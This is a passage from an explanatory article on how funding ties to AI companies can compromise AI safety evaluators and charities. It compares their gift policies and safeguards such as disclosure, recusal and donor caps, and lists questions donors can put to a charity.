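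Donors can test for bias by checking whether grantees ever take positions that might cost their funders money. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety and gets most of its money from Tallinn. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. But it still ranks Anthropic first, an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods, and it has no published policy on conflicts of interest. The low ratings suggest that Tallinn's funding hasn't secured Anthropic a good score, but an evaluator without these ties might still have ranked another company first.

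Transformer provides a smaller example. It printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder, alongside a disclosure of the funding.

### What the safeguards leave out

AI safety organisations have different rules about gifts from AI company employees. METR's *Why donate?* rules out gifts from anyone employed at a frontier AI company. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, has a similar rule. Transluce, a non-profit that investigates the behaviour of AI models, accepts such gifts and publishes how much of its income comes from them.

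| Organisation | Rule on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|
| METR | Refuses both, but uses the companies' models free of charge |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses both |
| Transluce | May accept both; 38% of its 2025 revenue came from staff and none from companies |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | No published policy on gifts from staff, as of March 2026 |

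**Refusing the money** is the clearest rule, but it is expensive. METR's head, Beth Barnes, once wrote on a forum that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses these gifts, which means giving up some of the richest and best-informed donors in the field. The stricter rule still doesn't stop its staff from hoping for jobs at Anthropic, and it can't make Anthropic share its data.

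Refusals also tend to cover money from a company and its staff but not from its investors. The Tarbell Center takes nothing from Anthropic's employees, but Coefficient Giving, the main funder of its publication, gets its money mainly from a couple who invested in Anthropic.

**Disclosure** costs much less. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees 6%. Readers can take this into account when judging its research, though nobody can tell them how much weight to give it. The policy counts only people who worked at an AI company when they gave, so it would not count a donation from an engineer who left Anthropic a month earlier with $50 million in shares.

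Disclosure also doesn't make the income safer. Suppose a charity with the same mix of donors spends $10 million a year, AI shares fall by 60%, and those donors cut their gifts in proportion to their losses. The charity would lose about $2.3 million.

**Recusal** means that people with a conflict of interest stand aside. When Transluce tests an AI company's models, it requires this of anyone who works for that company or has a significant financial interest in it. American heart specialists apply a similar rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that affect the company's products or competing ones.

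The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI models, has written a standard on independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds a large gap in the standard's checklist, which covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they have just left or are about to join. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous four years. One evaluator on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this, but it could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist question.

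Bak-Coleman is right that recent jobs and job offers belong on the list, and adding them would take almost no effort. Investments by competitors need attention too. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the investment but would still allow it to do the work.

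Recusal works less well for the people at the top of a foundation. Four of Coefficient Giving's five directors have ties to Anthropic. Most large decisions about AI safety affect Anthropic in some way, so if all four recused themselves from those decisions, the fifth director, Berger, would make them alone. New directors without such ties would help more than a stricter recusal rule.

**Caps on any one donor's share** protect a charity that may need to offend a donor. A charity that gets half its money from one person may have to dismiss half its staff if that person leaves. With a 10% cap, it could lose any one donor and carry on almost as before. But under that cap, a charity that has raised $9 million from other people could accept only $1 million of a $5 million offer.

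A cap on each donor's contribution also fails if the donors share the same ties. Ten Anthropic employees could each give 10% of a charity's budget and together fund all of it. For an organisation that tests AI models, a cap on the total from one company's staff and investors makes more sense.

**Public funding** removes the dependence on shareholders, and governments, unlike donors, can pass laws giving testers access to the models. But governments also have interests, including the success of their country's AI companies, and their priorities can change after an election. Public money isn't always separate from private money either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that a $10.9 million AI safety programme at the US National Science Foundation was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Curi reports that the White House would rather have the industry find ways to police itself, so American testers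 are unlikely to get compulsory access soon.

### What a donor can check

American charities file public tax returns, but these generally don't name the donors. Redwood's return, for example, shows its income collapsing without identifying who stopped giving. A donor who wants to know more has to ask, and a well-run charity should be able to answer questions like these in an email:

- How much of last year's income came from AI companies, from their current or former staff, and from their large investors? How much came from the biggest single donor?
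- Can a company veto or redact the charity's reports, and will readers know if it does?
- Has anyone working on a report been employed by the company in the past few years, or discussed a job there?
- What has the charity published that its largest funder, or a company it depends on, would have preferred not to see?

A donor who gives through a fund should also ask whether its managers own AI shares, and which applications they stand aside from.

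The answers matter most for organisations that test particular companies' models or advise governments on regulating them. When a tester concludes that a company's redacted evidence is reassuring, nobody else can check, so the tester's independence is a large part of what the donor is paying for. Ties matter less for a mathematical proof about how AI systems learn, because other mathematicians can check it whoever funded it.

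Small donors without ties to AI companies have an advantage because they can give to charities that refuse money from those companies' staff. Such a charity can't replace a teacher's $5,000 with a gift from an Anthropic engineer. If it is short of money, the teacher's gift may achieve more there than at an equally good charity that accepts gifts from both.
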